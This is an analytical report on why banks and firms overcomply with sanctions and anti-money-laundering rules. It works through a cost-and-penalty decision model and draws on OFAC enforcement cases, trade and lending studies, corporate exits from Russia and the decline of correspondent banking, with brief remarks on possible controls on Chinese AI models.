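Consider a hypothetical bank that serves small money transfer companies, which send migrants' wages home. Each company brings the bank $20,000 a year, and checking it costs $15,000. One company in a thousand proves to be working for someone on a sanctions list (p = 0.1%), and the authorities discover one such case in ten (q = 10%). If F is $100 million, the expected penalty is

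0.001 × 0.1 × $100,000,000 = $10,000

The total cost of $25,000 exceeds the margin, so the bank closes the accounts. If F is $30 million, the expected penalty falls to $3,000 and the total cost to $18,000, so the bank keeps them. The bank closes the accounts if F is above $50 million and keeps them if it is below. The companies are the same in both cases, and 999 in every 1,000 are lawful.

However, penalties do not always matter. Checking a company that brings in only $12,000 costs the bank more than it earns from that company, so the bank would drop it even if F were zero. Lower fines would not change that, but cheaper checks might.

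### What raises or lowers each term

F can be far larger than any fine. David Cohen, then a senior Treasury official, called losing access to the US financial system "a significant if not mortal wound" for banks and businesses (quoted in Smith and Poplin 2023, *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"*). In 2018, the Latvian bank ABLV collapsed within days of the Treasury naming it a money laundering concern. Fines have ranged from a few million dollars for Toll Holdings to billions for BNP Paribas, so two banks with the same customers may reasonably fear very different losses.

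F also falls partly on individuals. *A Private-Sector Perspective* points out that compliance officers and executives take a personal and professional risk when they recommend a customer who could later cause a penalty. If an officer turns away a good customer, the bank loses $20,000, but probably nobody will notice. The officer may therefore refuse customers that the bank would gain from keeping.

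Strict liability keeps the expected penalty high even for careful firms, because a bank that has done its checks can still be fined if it serves a forbidden customer. The Commerce Department fined FedEx on this basis for carrying controlled goods to forbidden destinations. FedEx argued that it moved millions of packages a day and did not know what was in them, but in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the department's reading of the law. Verdier fears that such a carrier may have to leave a market and stop delivering thousands of legal packages to avoid carrying a few illegal ones.

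OFAC softens strict liability by considering, among other things, whether a firm had an adequate compliance programme. But Smith and Poplin note that no single standard defines what is adequate. A firm can't tell in advance how much leniency it will get for its checks, so it leaves itself a margin of safety.

Vague rules affect p because a bank that can't judge customers one by one has to judge them in groups. Verdier says firms then rely on rough proxies such as nationality or location. Suppose nine-tenths of the money transfer companies are safe, with a p of 0.01%, and the rest are riskier, with a p of 0.91%. The average is still 0.1%, so with F at $100 million, a bank that can't tell them apart drops them all. If clearer rules let it separate the groups at the same cost, the expected penalty would be $10,000 for a safe company and $910,000 for a risky one, and the bank would keep the safe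 companies.

Uncertainty can also lead firms to do less than the law requires, since a firm may hope to escape punishment for a real violation. But De Koker and Casanovas (2024), in *"De-Risking", De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, cite work from the 1980s by Richard Craswell and John Calfee, who found that large penalties can lead uncertain firms to do more than the law requires. Firms may also do more because they expect the law to change. Verdier gives the example of banks that cut off Russian banks not yet under full sanctions, to avoid having to abandon contracts in a hurry later.

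Much of the cost of checking is fixed, so the cost per company rises when a bank serves fewer companies. Suppose the $15,000 in the example consists of $5,000 for each company plus a share of a $1 million annual bill for specialist staff and software, spread over 100 companies. If half the companies leave, the cost for each remaining company rises to $25,000, more than it brings in. The bank then stops serving all of them, even if the law and the remaining customers have not changed. A small bank that could attract only 50 such companies would never have started serving them. Overcompliance can therefore spread after the original fear has passed, and it should be greatest among small firms and in small markets.

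Refusing lawful business usually costs a firm nothing beyond the lost margin. In 2024 de Koker and Casanovas observed that supervisors generally did not examine why a bank had turned away a particular client or the quality of the data it had relied on. Banks could infer that supervisors were not much concerned. A penalty for refusal, R, would change the decision rule to

m + R > c + p × q × F

If F is $100 million, keeping the companies would leave the bank $5,000 worse off, so an expected cost of more than $5,000 for refusing them would persuade it to keep them. In principle, the EU's blocking statute creates this kind of cost. For Telekom Deutschland, F was probably too large for such a penalty to offset.

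### When firms report everyone

A firm can also protect itself by reporting customers instead of refusing them. Banks must tell the authorities about transactions they suspect are money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows how heavy fines can make these reports useless.

His model has a bank, a government and a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to examine the transfer, which gives it an imperfect warning signal, and can then pay to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report but not how suspicious the bank was. It then decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent transfer.

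Some hypothetical numbers show what follows. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. It flags 90 of the 100, along with 990 of the 9,900 innocent transfers. About 8.3% of the flagged transfers are then laundering, compared with 0.11% of the rest. If a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the bank reports a transfer when

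chance of laundering × 5% × fine > $100

This holds for flagged transfers once the fine exceeds $24,000, and for unflagged ones once it exceeds about $1.8 million. The fine must also be high enough for the bank to examine transfers at all, which takes about $68,000 if each examination costs $20. Between $68,000 and $1.8 million, the bank reports only the 1,080 flagged transfers, which narrows the government's search. Above $1.8 million, it reports all 10,000. One report in a hundred then concerns laundering, the same share as among all transfers, so the reports give the government no new information.

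In Takáts's model, prosecutions rise with fines at first and then fall back to where they started. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because governments investigate those crimes harder and a smaller fine then gives the bank the same incentive. His remedies include lower fines, a fee for each report to discourage false alarms, and a safe harbour from fines for banks that report well.

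US figures fit the theory but do not prove it. Reports by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the Treasury office that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not they suspected wrongdoing. But prosecutions may also have declined because prosecutors turned to other work after the attacks of September 2001.

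Italian evidence suggests the opposite. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. It compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones and found that an inspection led to about 18% more reports, an effect that came mainly from inspections that ended in some disciplinary step. Banks filed more reports that the authorities rated high-risk, as well as more rated low-risk. A later version by the same team, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), also used records of what investigators did with the reports, and again found that the increase included useful ones.

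This is good evidence that pressure on banks does not always lead to uninformative reports, but it doesn't refute Takáts. His model also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting, and the median Italian bank filed only two reports a quarter, which is far from excessive. The inspections were also not random, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the banks. *Are bankers "crying wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2023) found that after Italy began relying more on banks' own judgement in 2009, false alarms probably increased but missed cases probably fell. The researchers inferred the fall from a model because nobody can count undetected laundering. Italian reports have since more than doubled, to a record 162,000 in 2025 according to Ursino's *Suspicious transactions*, though the total does not show how many were useful.

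Requiring cloud companies to report customers who might be acting for restricted Chinese firms could create the same problem. If the government punished only missed reports, cloud companies would have reason to report almost any customer with a Chinese connection. The reports would then give officials little help in finding the real cases.

### Causes the formula leaves out

Reputation can make a firm refuse business that carries no legal risk. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, researchers at Yale published a list of which companies had left Russia and which had stayed. Verdier regards such lists as a form of "naming and shaming". A company listed as having stayed may lose customers at home even if all its Russian business is lawful. This reduces m, and clearer sanctions rules would not reverse it.

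A firm's bank may impose stricter terms than the law does. *A Private-Sector Perspective* describes loan agreements that forbid the borrower to use the money in any business involving a sanctions target, even if that business is lawful. A borrower who objects usually has to accept the clause or go without the loan. Suppose a medical supplier could earn $20,000 from a lawful sale to Iran but has a $50 million credit line with such a clause. Even a slight chance of losing the credit line outweighs the profit. Insurers can have a similar effect. Marine policies commonly withdraw cover where paying a claim would expose the insurer to sanctions, so a shipowner may be unsure whether a lawful voyage is insured. A forecast for one firm therefore needs to include the terms of its loans and insurance.

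Officials can also discourage lawful business without changing the law. In October 2019 the US Treasury accused Iran of abusing humanitarian trade and told companies to make extensive checks before selling food or medicine there, although such sales remained legal. The Trump administration's public pressure on users of Chinese models in 2026 was a similar warning. Reassuring firms seems to work less well. In 2014 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, cautioned banks against cutting off whole classes of customers without considering individual risk. De Koker and Casanovas argue that continuing large fines mostly cancelled out such statements.

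The most direct evidence of how firms make these decisions comes from South Africa. The law there let banks use simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, but not all banks did so. To find out why, De Koker and Symington (2011), in *Conservative compliance behavior*, interviewed banks' compliance officers and tested the answers at two workshops with compliance staff and regulators. They identified 14 general drivers of cautious behaviour, which can be sorted by the part of the decision each mainly affects.

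| Part of the decision | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Chance of a breach (p) | Unclear law; lack of expertise |
| Loss from a breach (F) | Fear of penalties for the bank and its staff; belief that the supervisor would not tolerate mistakes; wish to keep on good terms with the supervisor |
| Cost of treating customers differently (c) | Computer systems that were expensive to change; uniform procedures across the group; rigid rules in place of staff discretion; expected changes in the law |
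| Outside the formula | Compliance culture; conservative industry habits; requirements of foreign owners and correspondent banks; foreign examples; other business risks, such as fraud |

Several of these reasons would remain even if fines were cut or the rule were clearer. One officer said it was "right and desirable that banks should be conservative." To simplify their checks, some banks would have had to change their enrolment forms and core computer systems, which can take years. Others feared that simpler checks would expose them to identity fraud or leave them with less information for selling other products. Some officers saw caution as a kind of insurance, because a good relationship with the supervisor brought informal guidance and leniency when something went wrong.

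The study does not show how much each driver mattered, and compliance officers had reason to present their caution as good culture. It also covered unnecessary checks rather than refused customers, although de Koker and Casanovas see many of the same causes behind account closures. For someone drafting a rule, its most useful finding is that some banks did not change their practices even when the law explicitly allowed them to.

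### Do governments want firms to stop at the line?

Verdier doubts that a careful firm could find the legal line and stop there, as complaints about overcompliance often assume. Compliance staff have to judge many transactions with limited time and information, and he quotes the legal scholar Emmanuel Breen's remark that "prudence is an inherent component of any compliance programme". Firms that try to work close to the line can also look as if they are crossing it. Several foreign banks removed sanctioned names from payment instructions sent to New York. They said their own staff had already checked the payments and the names would only cause delays. US authorities treated the practice as evasion, and many of the banks paid large fines.

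Some officials want firms to do more than the law requires. Secondary sanctions are meant to have this effect on foreign firms. John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, prefers broad embargoes and has complained that the Treasury's explanations of its rules are "little more than roadmaps" for violators. *A Private-Sector Perspective* accepts that overcompliance can be useful against a military aggressor, particularly when the UN Security Council cannot agree on sanctions. Verdier also suggests that one reason for vague rules is that they create work for the lawyers and consultants who interpret them.

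Governments do not always intend overcompliance, however. Verdier notes that officials were reportedly surprised by how quickly companies left Russia in 2022 and by the effect on food and energy markets. He adds that measures against money laundering are meant to stop criminal payments, so blocking an innocent one achieves nothing, whereas sanctions are often meant to weaken a whole economy, so the extra losses from overcompliance may serve their purpose.

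A control on AI models could have either kind of aim. If officials do not say which they want, firms will have to guess, and it will be hard to judge whether the additional withdrawals are a success.

Smith and Poplin argue that even a government that welcomes overcompliance may regret it, because it weakens sanctions as a bargaining tool. A target has less reason to make concessions if it expects firms to stay away after the sanctions end. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of many secondary sanctions. In May 2016 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, met major European banks to encourage them to do business in Iran, but few were willing. Some were still bound by settlements that barred them from taking on new high-risk business, and others thought the remaining American sanctions made it too risky. The United States left the agreement two years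 later, which gave them another reason for caution. If Washington offered to lift restrictions on Chinese models as part of a trade deal, Beijing would have to consider whether American companies would start using them again.

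## Checking the estimate against OFAC enforcement

The decision rule requires an estimate of what a firm would lose if it were caught serving a forbidden customer. For American sanctions, this estimate can come from OFAC's published method for setting penalties and its account of each settlement. The chance of being caught is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how many violations OFAC misses. So several researchers have instead measured how far trade and lending fell after governments imposed sanctions or fined someone for breaking them.

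### How OFAC sets a penalty

Under the emergency act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. OFAC usually starts from a lower base penalty, which depends on whether the firm reported the violation voluntarily and whether the case is "egregious". An article on JD Supra explains that whether a case is egregious depends mainly on whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it knew about the conduct.

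TradeStation, an online brokerage in Florida, settled with OFAC in March 2026 after both of its safeguards against customers logging in from sanctioned places failed. One had not worked on the mobile app since 2018, because new software made it check the location of TradeStation's American server instead of the customer's. In June 2021 an employee switched off the other to install an update and forgot to switch it back on. For almost a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea traded on their phones, making 481 trades worth $4,442,645. TradeStation discovered the fault in June 2022 and reported the trades.

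The trades averaged $9,236. If every trade had been that size, the base penalty could have taken four values:

| | TradeStation reports the trades | OFAC learns of them another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of each trade: $2.2 million | A fixed sum for each trade, $10,000 at this size: $4.8 million |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum: $90.8 million | The legal maximum: $181.7 million |

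The fixed sums come from a schedule in OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*. The schedule rises in steps, so a payment of $1,100 is assigned the same sum as one of $9,900. Reporting the trades roughly halves the base penalty. If OFAC finds the case egregious, the base penalty is about 40 times as large.

OFAC judged that TradeStation's case was not egregious, which set the base penalty at $2,221,322. It then halved the penalty to $1,110,661 after weighing its General Factors. The aggravating factors were a year of neglect after a warning letter about similar faults, the harm to the sanctions, and the firm's size and sophistication. The mitigating factors were prompt repairs, cooperation, and the tiny share of the firm's business that the trades represented. OFAC did not explain how much weight it gave each factor.

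The guidelines set no fixed discount for having a compliance programme. In 2019 OFAC published a framework describing what it expects of one, including commitment from management, controls, training and regular testing. TradeStation's programme checked every customer against OFAC's main list daily and screened their home addresses. OFAC did not list any of this among the mitigating factors, and instead gave credit for the repairs TradeStation made afterwards.

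TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the trades, so it paid more than 555 times that revenue. If OFAC found every violation, a broker with the same revenue and fine per trade would lose money on a region once about one trade in 555 was forbidden. If OFAC found one violation in ten, the threshold would be about one in 55, so a region where one trade in 100 was forbidden would still be worth serving, leaving aside legal bills and the cost of checks. Whether the fine justifies leaving a region therefore depends on the chance of discovery, which the broker has to guess.

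Bank of America did worse in October 2026, when it paid $11,662,930 over 475 violations worth about $14.8 million, according to a specialist blog post, Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). Most of the payments passed through blocked Russian banks that a vendor's directory still listed as routes. The bank's filter flagged some of them, but analysts cleared them as false alarms, and the software then suppressed later alerts that matched the cleared ones. The bank had voluntarily reported only 62 of the violations, and it answered some of OFAC's questions late or incompletely. OFAC gave it no reduction from the base penalty. The sum was still small beside the more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the bank that the U.S. Treasury announced the same day.

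TradeStation paid 25 cents for each dollar of forbidden business, and Bank of America paid 79 cents. Firms that knowingly break the rules can pay many times the value of the business. Gracetown, a New York property manager, kept dealing with property of the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska after OFAC told it he was under sanctions. The property was worth $103,750 and the penalty was $7.1 million, or $68 for each dollar, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown Inc. for Sanctions Violations*. But OFAC can be lenient even in egregious cases. An American who had helped run four Syrian property companies faced a base penalty of $7,554,000, the legal maximum for 20 violations, and OFAC settled for half in February 2026.

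On this record, a firm that makes honest mistakes and reports them loses a modest sum. If firms expected all their mistakes to be treated this way, fines alone would explain little overcompliance. They might still worry about a mistake that officials later call reckless, or about a criminal case.

### BNP Paribas, 2014

Most large criminal cases have involved foreign banks, and BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, paid the most. It pleaded guilty in June 2014 to conspiring to break American sanctions. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Sudan accounted for about $6.4 billion of this, and the bank's Geneva branch handled much of that business.

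Most of the clients, and the staff who served them, were outside the United States, but the payments were in dollars and cleared through New York, either at BNP's own branch or at another bank. BNP's employees left clients' names out of the payment messages so that staff in New York wouldn't stop the payments. In Geneva they also used smaller banks in other countries. A Sudanese bank's money moved first to an account held by one of these banks, which then sent the dollars through New York under its own name. A compliance officer warned in 2005 that this arrangement circumvented the embargo, but the business continued.

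*Financial sanctions*, published by The Conversation, reports that in 2015 the court ordered BNP to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a fine of $140 million. The forfeiture roughly matched the value of the illegal transactions, a much lower ratio than Gracetown's, but the total was large because BNP had done so much illegal business. New York State's financial regulator also suspended dollar clearing through the New York branch for parts of the bank, mainly its oil, gas and commodity finance business, for all of 2015. More than a dozen employees left at the regulator's insistence. BNP kept its New York licence, without which it would have had great difficulty serving large companies.

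Mallard and Hanson's *Embedded extraterritoriality* gives a reason why even banks that thought they hid nothing feared such a loss. Mallard and Hanson interviewed former American officials and compliance officers at global banks. One expert in banking compliance told them that until 2005 the industry's standard had been "don't ask, don't tell", meaning that American banks did not ask whether a payment involved a sanctioned country and foreign banks did not volunteer it. That year the authorities penalised the Dutch bank ABN Amro because its Dubai branch had sent payments for Iranian and Libyan banks through New York without naming them. Foreign bankers then found that a practice many of them had regarded as normal could count as concealment. OFAC's fine was $80 million, small by later standards.

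Mallard and Hanson count more than 27 American cases over sanctions violations between 2009 and 2015. They argue that many banks responded by installing American-designed screening software throughout their groups, and that staff abroad now routinely apply American law where it doesn't bind them. Once a filter in Singapore contains OFAC's list, it can stop a payment in euros as easily as one in dollars, without a manager deciding each time to go beyond the law. Interviews are good evidence of how this happens, but they can't measure how much lawful business it stops.

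### Penalties and trade with sanctioned countries

The most direct attempt to measure the effect of enforcement is Early and Peterson's *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (2024), which examines trade from 2003 to 2015 between countries under American sanctions and countries other than the United States. If firms learn from other firms' punishments, this trade should fall after American penalties become more frequent and heavier. Early and Peterson found significant declines, even when the penalised firm came from neither trading country. For example, trade between Brazil and Iran could fall after a fine on a French bank. The fined firm's own withdrawal cannot account for such a fall, so fear among other firms becomes a more likely explanation.

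*Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson 2022), an earlier companion study of American firms over the same years, found that OFAC's penalties also reduced American trade with sanctioned states. That result is harder to interpret as overcompliance, because sanctions forbid much of this trade and some of the decline is presumably firms starting to obey the law. Trade between Brazil and Iran, by contrast, is mostly lawful, at least if the buyer doesn't pay in dollars and Washington has not threatened secondary sanctions. The study of third countries therefore comes closer to measuring lawful trade that firms abandoned.

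Timing is its main weakness. Many of the largest penalties concerned Iran and came between 2009 and 2015, when the United States and the European Union were also tightening their sanctions on Iran. A statistical model can only imperfectly separate the effect of the penalties from the effects of new laws and a shrinking Iranian economy when all three occur within a few years. The finding is a correlation, as the authors say. The data also cover trade between whole countries, so they can't show whether a Brazilian exporter gave up a lawful or an unlawful sale.

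The evidence about how fear spreads is also incomplete. Early and another colleague, Keith Preble, found that OFAC fines prominent firms more heavily, which would make sense if it wanted others to notice. The Trade War Lab, a research group, noted in an August 2026 review that they had not tested whether other firms then change their behaviour.

Other economists have used gravity models to measure the effect of sanctions themselves. These models predict trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, then estimate how far trade falls below that prediction when sanctions are in force. Accounting for economic size excludes at least part of the trade that a poorer target would have lost anyway. *The Impact of US Trade Sanctions* (2024) applied this method to 79 countries from 1980 to 2020 and found that a one-step increase in the intensity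 of complete American trade sanctions cut American trade with the target by about 76%. Trade between the targets and third countries also fell significantly, though many of those countries had not imposed such sanctions themselves.

Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov (2024), in *Identifying and quantifying the extraterritorial effects of sanctions*, also found strong effects on countries outside the dispute, and pointed out that ignoring them can distort estimates of the effect on the sanctioning country's own trade. Suppose American trade with a target falls by 50% and Japanese trade with it by 20%. A researcher who used Japan as the baseline for trade without sanctions would compare the remaining 50% of American trade with the remaining 80% of Japanese trade, and conclude that American trade had fallen by only 37.5%. The estimate would also miss the 20% of trade that Japanese firms gave up, perhaps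 unnecessarily.

### German banks at home and abroad

Data from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, allow a sharper comparison, because German banks must report both their own lending in each country and that of their foreign branches and subsidiaries. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues, 2023) uses such records. According to the researchers' article in The Conversation, which covers lending from 2002 to 2015, banks in Germany sharply reduced their business in countries under sanctions, while their foreign affiliates on average increased theirs relative to the parent.

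The increase depended on where the affiliate was. Affiliates in countries outside the Financial Action Task Force increased their positions by an average of 95% relative to German banks inside it. In countries that the task force had blacklisted, the figure was 151%.

These percentages compare one group of banks with another, so the 95% does not mean that lending nearly doubled. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt and its affiliate in a country outside the task force each lend €100 million to a sanctioned country, and Frankfurt then cuts its lending to €50 million. An affiliate lending 95% more than Frankfurt would be lending €97.5 million, slightly less than before. An affiliate in a blacklisted country would be lending about €125 million, which is more than before. The researchers report that some affiliates did raise their lending in absolute terms.

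The comparison deals well with the target's weaker economy. If Iranian companies want fewer loans, they want fewer from both Frankfurt and the affiliate, so falling demand shouldn't by itself open a gap between the two. It would do so only if the affiliates had different customers, which is possible because banks don't choose branch locations at random.

The evidence is less useful for separating lawful lending from unlawful. The Frankfurt parent may have stopped loans that the sanctions forbade and also given up loans they allowed. Its affiliate may have been evading the rules, taking over lawful business that the parent no longer wanted, or making loans that were forbidden to the parent but not to the affiliate. European sanctions bind a German bank's foreign branches, but generally not a subsidiary incorporated abroad. The researchers leave open whether the cost of checks or the fear of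 litigation causes the difference. Either explanation would fit the decision rule, because checks are cheaper and enforcement is weaker in some countries.

These figures give a rough size for the effect of location. If affiliates outside the task force held 95% more than banks inside it, the banks inside held about 49% less (1 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 0.51), and about 60% less than affiliates in blacklisted countries (1 ÷ 2.51 ≈ 0.40). Some of the gap must be forbidden lending that affiliates continued, so the extra lawful lending that banks gave up because of their location was probably less than half. The affiliates may also have given up some lawful lending, which this comparison would not detect.

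### Firms that left Russia and firms that stayed

A bank can easily reduce its lending by not renewing loans. The sanctions on Russia since 2022 affected companies with factories, shops and partners in the country, which are harder to give up. Verdier describes American-run joint ventures that remained lawful as long as the Russian partner was not under sanctions. Several US companies still left because they were unsure what the managers could sign and where the products would end up, and some sold their share to a competitor from a third country. This is a fairly pure case of overcompliance, and the factories that were sold may well have kept running under their new owners.

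The reasons for other departures are less clear. McDonald's announced in May 2022 that it would sell its more than 800 Russian restaurants, although it was legal to sell hamburgers in Moscow. It cited the humanitarian crisis and an unpredictable business environment, but fear of sanctions may also have contributed.

The companies on Yale's list that cut back in Russia without any sanctions at home included Sinopec, China's state oil company; the Indian firms Tata Motors and Tata Steel; and Air Astana, Kazakhstan's main airline. Air Astana suspended its flights to Russia after insurers withdrew cover for them. Kazakhstan had not forbidden the flights, but the airline could not operate them without insurance, whether or not it feared a fine. A forecast based only on the airline's exposure to American penalties would have missed the suspension.

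The Yale researchers counted more than 1,000 companies that had cut back their Russian operations, while noting that some remained. The economists Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani counted 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries that owned subsidiaries in Russia at the time of the invasion. By late November 2022, about nine months later, only 8.5% had sold or closed at least one. The Yale team disputed the sample, but much of the difference comes from definitions. If a company stopped advertising and new investment but kept its Russian subsidiary, the Yale team would count it as cutting back, while Evenett and Pisani would count it as staying.

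Companies that stayed in Russia did not always feel safe. From late 2022, Russia required many foreign sellers to accept at least 50% less than the valuation of their business and to pay a levy as well, so leaving could mean losing most of the investment. Raiffeisen Bank International, an Austrian bank, made more than half its 2022 profit in Russia. It reduced its lending there but still owned its Russian bank in 2024, when a US Treasury official warned that its Russian business put its access to the American financial system at risk. This was the threat Washington could carry out most easily, and it quickly led the bank to abandon a planned €1.5 billion deal over a shareholding linked to Deripaska in May of that year, but the bank did not leave Russia.

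In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Large Chinese banks with dollar business then began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including some for civilian goods. In March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. Smaller regional banks with little US business to lose continued to take payments, and some traders moved to them. A single month's trade figures can't show how much of the lost trade was lawful, and Russian demand may also have changed.

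### How large a response to expect

None of these studies isolates the percentage of lawful business that firms abandon (A in the sum of effects), but they do support a range. A reasonable upper estimate of the effect of location is that banks in countries that enforce sanctions strictly do about half as much business with a target as affiliates elsewhere. The 76% fall in American trade under complete sanctions is larger, but most of it must be trade that the rules forbade, so it would be a poor forecast of overcompliance.

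Firms with large fixed investments respond more slowly and less, at least at first. A better starting point for them is the 8.5% of Western companies that had sold or closed a Russian subsidiary within nine months, though this leaves out companies that had only reduced their business in other ways. Both figures concern a country at the centre of a serious international dispute, and firms would probably respond less to a narrower or less prominent rule.

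A bank's exposure to the United States then moves the estimate up or down. A foreign bank that clears dollars in New York may respond much as an American bank does, even when no American law applies to the transaction. A regional Chinese bank without dollar business may not respond at all, or may gain the customers that larger banks turn away. An average of the two would describe neither and would miss any business that moved from one to the other.

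## Checking the estimate against the withdrawal of correspondent banks

The studies of sanctions measured business with countries that governments had deliberately cut off, but banks have also withdrawn from many countries under no comparable sanctions. Since 2011, large banks have ended relationships with smaller ones in places such as Vanuatu, Belize and Croatia, which has hurt exporters, migrants and aid workers as well as any criminals among the customers. This is probably the best-recorded case of de-risking. It is relevant to companies that host AI models because, like them, a correspondent bank may have to answer for people it has never dealt with.

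### One payment from Vanuatu

Suppose a builder in Port Vila, the capital of Vanuatu, owes $40,000 to a roofing supplier in Houston. His bank has no direct access to the American payment system, so it keeps dollars on deposit at a larger bank in New York, its correspondent. The builder pays his bank in vatu, the local currency, and his bank sends the New York bank an instruction over SWIFT, the messaging network that most banks use for payments abroad. The New York bank compares the names with OFAC's sanctions list, looks for signs of money laundering, takes $40,000 from the Port Vila bank's account and sends it to the supplier's bank in Houston. Without the account in New York, the Port Vila bank would have to pay through another bank that had one, perhaps in Sydney.

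The New York bank's customer is the Port Vila bank. The New York bank knows about the builder only what the payment message contains and what the Port Vila bank reports about its checks. If he is buying the roof for someone on OFAC's list, the New York bank may have broken the sanction without knowing it.

Some hypothetical figures show how little risk it takes to end such a relationship. The Port Vila bank sends 4,000 payments a year, and New York earns $25 on each, or $100,000. Reviewing the Port Vila bank's controls costs New York $90,000 a year, however many payments it sends. One payment in 100,000 is forbidden, the authorities discover one forbidden payment in ten, and each discovery costs New York $5 million. The expected penalty is

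4,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $20,000

The New York bank would lose $10,000 a year, so it closes the account. If the Port Vila bank sent 8,000 payments a year, the New York bank would earn $200,000, spend the same $90,000 on checks and expect $40,000 in penalties, so it would keep the account. Over 25 years, closing the smaller account blocks about one forbidden payment and almost 100,000 lawful ones.

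### The record since 2011

The fullest data come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI, 2023), a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements. The committee counted active correspondents, the foreign banks that exchanged SWIFT payment messages with a given country's banks. The table shows the changes between 2011 and 2022.

| Region | Correspondents, all currencies | Correspondents, dollar payments | Countries reached directly, on average |
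|---|---|---|---|
| Americas except North America | −47% | −50% | −24% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% | −38% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% | −15% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% | −13% |
| Rest of Europe | −34% | −41% | −18% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% | −9% |
| North America | −19% | −19% | −7% |

These figures count links between banks and countries, so a bank that serves thirty countries counts thirty times. If a New York bank drops two of its three customers in Vanuatu, the count does not change, so the figures can understate closures. They can also overstate closures, because some branches are listed as separate banks, so a group that merges two branches may appear to have withdrawn.

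The larger fall in dollar links looks like a response to American enforcement, but euro links fell further in some places. In the Caribbean, euro links fell by 59% and dollar links by 51%. In Eastern Africa, they fell by 55% and 44%. Fear of American fines cannot fully explain the falls there, unless banks that worried about dollar payments also closed the euro accounts.

The CPMI ended its annual review with the data for 2022, so later evidence is patchier. It is strongest for the Pacific islands, where the World Bank's *Safeguarding financial lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) finds that the number of correspondent relationships has fallen by 60% since 2011, twice the world average. In March 2026 the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) described the number of correspondents as "unsustainably low". Two months later an official of the Asian Development Bank acknowledged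 that withdrawal was still a growing problem, according to PINA's *ADB, partners move to safeguard Pacific access to global banking* (2026). Micronesia, the group of islands that includes Kiribati and Palau, had only 23 correspondent links left in 2022, so a few more closures could isolate a whole country.

### Low profit, money laundering, sanctions and mergers

In 2015 the World Bank surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller ones. According to TXF News' *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*, about half of the authorities had seen a decline in correspondent banking, as had three quarters of the large banks, which made the decisions to withdraw. At about the same time, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Arab Monetary Fund surveyed 216 banks in 17 Arab countries, and 39% reported a significant loss of correspondent relationships.

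A later survey by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, asked correspondents why they had ended relationships. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) reports that about 40% cited a change in business strategy. About a third cited low profit, because of the cost of checks or for other economic reasons, and about 22% cited compliance or reputation. These answers do not separate low profit from regulation, because the cost of checks can make a small account unprofitable. In the case of Port Vila, a bank could truthfully give either reason.

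*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of local banks in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, North Africa and the Middle East, which 91 of the 131 banks invited answered in full. For 37%, the main reason for losing accounts was that they brought in too little business to justify the cost of extra checks. Another 32% chose stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% blamed weaker demand from their own customers. A bank that has lost its correspondent has a motive to blame regulators rather than its own poor controls, but the correspondents gave similar answers.

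Rice and von Peter tested these explanations by comparing the percentage of correspondents that each country lost between 2012 and 2018 with its economic growth, trade, perceived corruption, years under US sanctions and standing with the Financial Action Task Force. Countries that the task force had repeatedly named as high-risk lost 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. Losses were also larger in countries perceived as more corrupt and smaller in those whose economies and trade grew faster.

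Mergers explained little of the withdrawal. Most of those between major banks came before 2012, and greater concentration among a country's own banks had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for the other factors. A country's size also made little difference to the percentage of correspondents it lost. This is some evidence against the fixed-cost argument, under which small markets should lose more. The size of each bank may matter more than the size of its country. The same percentage loss is also more serious for a country that began with six correspondents than for one that began with six hundred.

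The number of years a country had been under US sanctions did not have the expected effect. Congo and South Sudan gained correspondents despite long-standing sanctions, and some of the sanctioned countries that lost many, such as Syria and Yemen, were also on the task force's high-risk list. Sanctions enforcement may still have mattered, because some countries may have lost their correspondents before 2012, and sanctions on a few politicians, as in Congo, differ greatly from an embargo. A fine can also frighten banks away from countries that are not under sanctions.

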